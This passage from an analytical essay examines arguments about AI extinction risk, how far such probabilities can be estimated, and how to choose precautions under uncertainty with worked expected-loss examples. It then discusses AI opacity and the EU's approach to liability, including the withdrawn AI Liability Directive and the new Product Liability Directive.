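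A related argument is that the future can go badly in far more ways than it can go well. Counting the bad possibilities helps only if someone can also say how likely training is to lead to them. Most ways of arranging a car's parts produce a car that will not drive, yet most cars leave the factory working because nobody assembles them at random. Developers do not pick an AI model's goals at random either. The experiments on emergent misalignment are some evidence about how likely training is to lead to bad outcomes.

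The inference to "disaster is likely" is also an undermining error, because if nobody knows what AI will do, nobody knows that disaster is likely. But many people who say it want caution, which can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. A passenger who thinks a plane has a 1% chance of crashing expects it to land safely but still has an excellent reason not to board. If the conclusion is only that AI calls for precautions, the error is a misstatement of the premise. The nearest true premise is that nobody has shown the chance of very great harm to be negligible. How strict the precautions should be depends on how large that chance is, and people disagree about whether anyone can estimate it.

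### Can anyone put a number on the risk of extinction?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should ignore such estimates. In their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using different records might change the estimate by 20% or so. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

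Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

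That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, lasting months, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
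| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high on average, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess does not provide one.

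Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether they are good at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

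That is too strong. The number is so high because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter, and luck on all the others hides the difference. A direct check needs far fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts could therefore reveal that someone is overestimating the risk if they say 1% when the truth is one in a million. Revealing the same error in someone who says one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events, however, and skill at forecasting floods and bankruptcies may not carry over to human extinction.

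Narayanan and Kapoor do think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. They also suggested trusting superforecasters more than AI experts, if one trusts anybody, but the record on milestones has since weakened that suggestion. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. This does not show that the experts are right about extinction, but it removes a reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates.

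Aryeh Englander made a more basic objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the blog was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Englander asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor justify treating the two sides differently by arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

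Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom is the wrong quantity for choosing a policy. A government needs to know how much a given measure would change the risk. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and people were sure to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd.

### Choosing without an exact number

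An exact probability is often unnecessary. Suppose that a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and that all anyone can say about its probability is that it lies between 1% and 20%. The expected loss, which is the probability times the size of the loss, then lies between 10 and 200. Consider two precautions, each of which would remove the risk completely:

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss | Precaution costing 5 | Precaution costing 50 |
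|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | worth it | not worth it |
| 5% | 50 | worth it | breaks even |
| 20% | 200 | worth it | worth it |

The cheap precaution is justified at every probability in the range, so people whose estimates of the risk differ twentyfold can agree to pay for it. The expensive one is justified only if the probability is above 5%, so more argument and evidence would be useful in settling whether it is.

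Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. If a precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth buying when the probability p satisfies

p > c / (r × L)

A precaution that halves the risk is therefore worth taking at any probability above 1%, the bottom of the range, if it costs 5, but only above 10% if it costs 50.

The range itself may be in dispute. With the tournament's medians, the expected loss would be 30 for the AI experts and 3.8 for the superforecasters, so only the experts would accept a full precaution costing 5, though both groups would accept one costing 3. Many people would also count extinction as a loss of far more than 1,000 units. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this leads to something like Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. If the loss is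 a billion units, a probability of one in a million would justify spending almost 1,000. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion for an event like this, so drastic measures could depend on a number that someone made up.

When the range of estimates is wide, it also matters which number people use. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs to an estimate span several orders of magnitude, and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, mostly because of the 10% case. Bates is right that the average makes the typical case look worse than it is, but it is the correct figure for someone deciding now whether to pay for a precaution, because the high-risk case counts in proportion to its danger.

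When the range of plausible probabilities is too wide to settle whether a precaution is worthwhile, it can be worth paying to narrow it. Suppose a loss of 1,000 units is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 20%, and a precaution costing 50 would prevent it. Without more information, people should buy the precaution, because the expected loss is 105. If a study could reveal the true probability, they would buy the precaution only if it were 20%, and otherwise accept an expected loss of 10. Their average cost would fall from 50 to 30, so the study is worth up to 20 units. This is one argument for testing models and reporting incidents, both of which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero.

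People can compare precautions across a range of possible risk levels, and they can assess particular models, as METR did with Anthropic's. It is therefore a mistake to argue for doing nothing on the grounds that nobody can assess the risk. However, nobody has a reliable single figure for the chance of extinction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments not base drastic measures on such a figure alone. The lack of a reliable figure also doesn't support a policy that makes sense only if the risk is close to zero.

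### Three reasons why people cannot see inside

The argument that nobody can be held responsible for a system nobody understands depends on what stops people from understanding it. DataEthics' *How the machine 'thinks'* introduces a 2016 article in which Jenna Burrell, of Berkeley's School of Information, distinguished three obstacles. A company or government may keep the system secret, the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, or the method it has learned may be hard for anyone to follow, even experts with full access.

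Each obstacle needs a different remedy. A court order can overcome secrecy, and an independent expert can help someone who cannot read code. If the learned model is itself hard to understand, only interpretability research or a simpler model helps much.

Arguments that excuse a company often use the opacity of its model to justify the company's own secrecy. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and says that the decision came from a neural network, which nobody can explain. It may be true that nobody can explain how the network combined its inputs. But the customer might also ask which data the bank used, where it got them, how often the network wrongly turns away people who would have repaid, whether it refuses more women than men, and who decided to rely on it. The bank knows the answers to most of these questions and could find out the rest by testing. If it answers all of them by saying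 that AI is a black box, it is using a real limit of science to excuse what it has chosen not to disclose or check.

Developers of large models also keep ordinary secrets. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training compute out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Those may be good reasons, but OpenAI knew all three facts and could have published them without any advance in interpretability.

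Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, describes two court cases with different outcomes. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit agency keep its scoring formula as a trade secret. The agency could have disclosed the formula, so secrecy was the only obstacle to examining it. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life, partly because the government had kept the risk model secret and neither the court nor the people flagged by the system could check how it worked.

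### How the law can deal with opacity

In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission listed opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as separate features of many AI technologies. It argued that these features can make it hard to check whether a system obeys the law, and hard for people it harms to win compensation. If a self-driving car misidentifies an object and hits someone, the injured person may have to prove that the car had a defect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. That may require evidence held only by the manufacturer, or an explanation of the error when nobody knows why it happened.

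The Commission's White Paper states that companies remain fully responsible for making their AI comply with existing consumer protection rules. It also discusses whether the law should change the burden of proof. Such a change would leave the system as opaque as before, but it would determine who bears the consequences of that opacity.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which someone is at fault. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), victims would have had to show that someone had broken an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then have presumed the link unless the defendant rebutted it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*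 page.

Frattone notes that the proposal left fault and foreseeability undefined, and that its preamble seemed to exclude harm from decisions people made on an AI system's advice, even though they often accept such advice without much scrutiny. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice appeared on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

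The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, to replace the one from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, and the Council of the European Union circulated a correction in April 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

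The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. It deals with secrecy by requiring courts to order manufacturers to hand over relevant evidence when a claim is plausible, while protecting trade secrets. If a manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which helps people who lack expertise.

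Article 10(4) also covers systems that nobody can fully explain. Even after disclosure, a claimant may face excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume them if the claimant shows that they are likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system (Council of the European Union, 2024). The claimant does not have to explain those workings or show how they make the case difficult.

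Suppose a household robot with an AI vision system knocks over a pan of boiling water and burns its owner. She sues, and the manufacturer hands over test results and incident reports showing that the same model has knocked things over in a dozen other kitchens. Nobody can say what in the network made the robot move its arm. Under a strict standard of proof, she might lose for that reason. Under Article 10(4), the court could find that full proof was excessively difficult and a defect likely, and presume what she could not prove. The manufacturer could still win by showing, for example, that someone had covered the robot's camera.

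The directive also covers cases where the manufacturer argues that nobody could have predicted what the AI did. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Many legal systems have long treated animals similarly. A dog's owner often has to pay for a bite they didn't foresee, because it was the owner who chose to keep the dog.

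Ignorance can excuse a manufacturer under one defence, which requires it to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. An AI developer might argue that a model's fault was hidden in billions of parameters, but people can discover a defect without being able to explain it. A developer that had never run a simple test for emergent misalignment, for instance, would have a poor defence. The defence should also get harder to use as interpretability improves.

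The directive leaves large gaps. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so it would not help the person the bank refused. It also does not cover property used only for business, or free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. In these cases victims depend on other laws, which differ from country to country. Frattone thinks withdrawing the other directive therefore hurts victims more than companies. Compensation after the event can also do little about a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or leaves nobody to sue.

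Regulators can act before any harm occurs, even if they don't understand the system. They can choose which models to examine based on training compute, require tests and incident reports, and forbid some uses until a developer produces evidence of safety. Theorems showing that no general method can check every possible program do not prevent any of this.

It is a mistake to infer that nobody can be held responsible for an AI system because nobody understands it. A court needs to know who sold the product, whom it hurt and whether it was as safe as people could expect, and it can often settle all of that without an explanation of how the network works. People alarmed about AI make the same mistake when they call for a ban on the ground that the law cannot be applied to AI at all. Opacity does make some harms harder to trace and prove, which is a good reason to change the burden of proof, as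 the EU has done for some of them.
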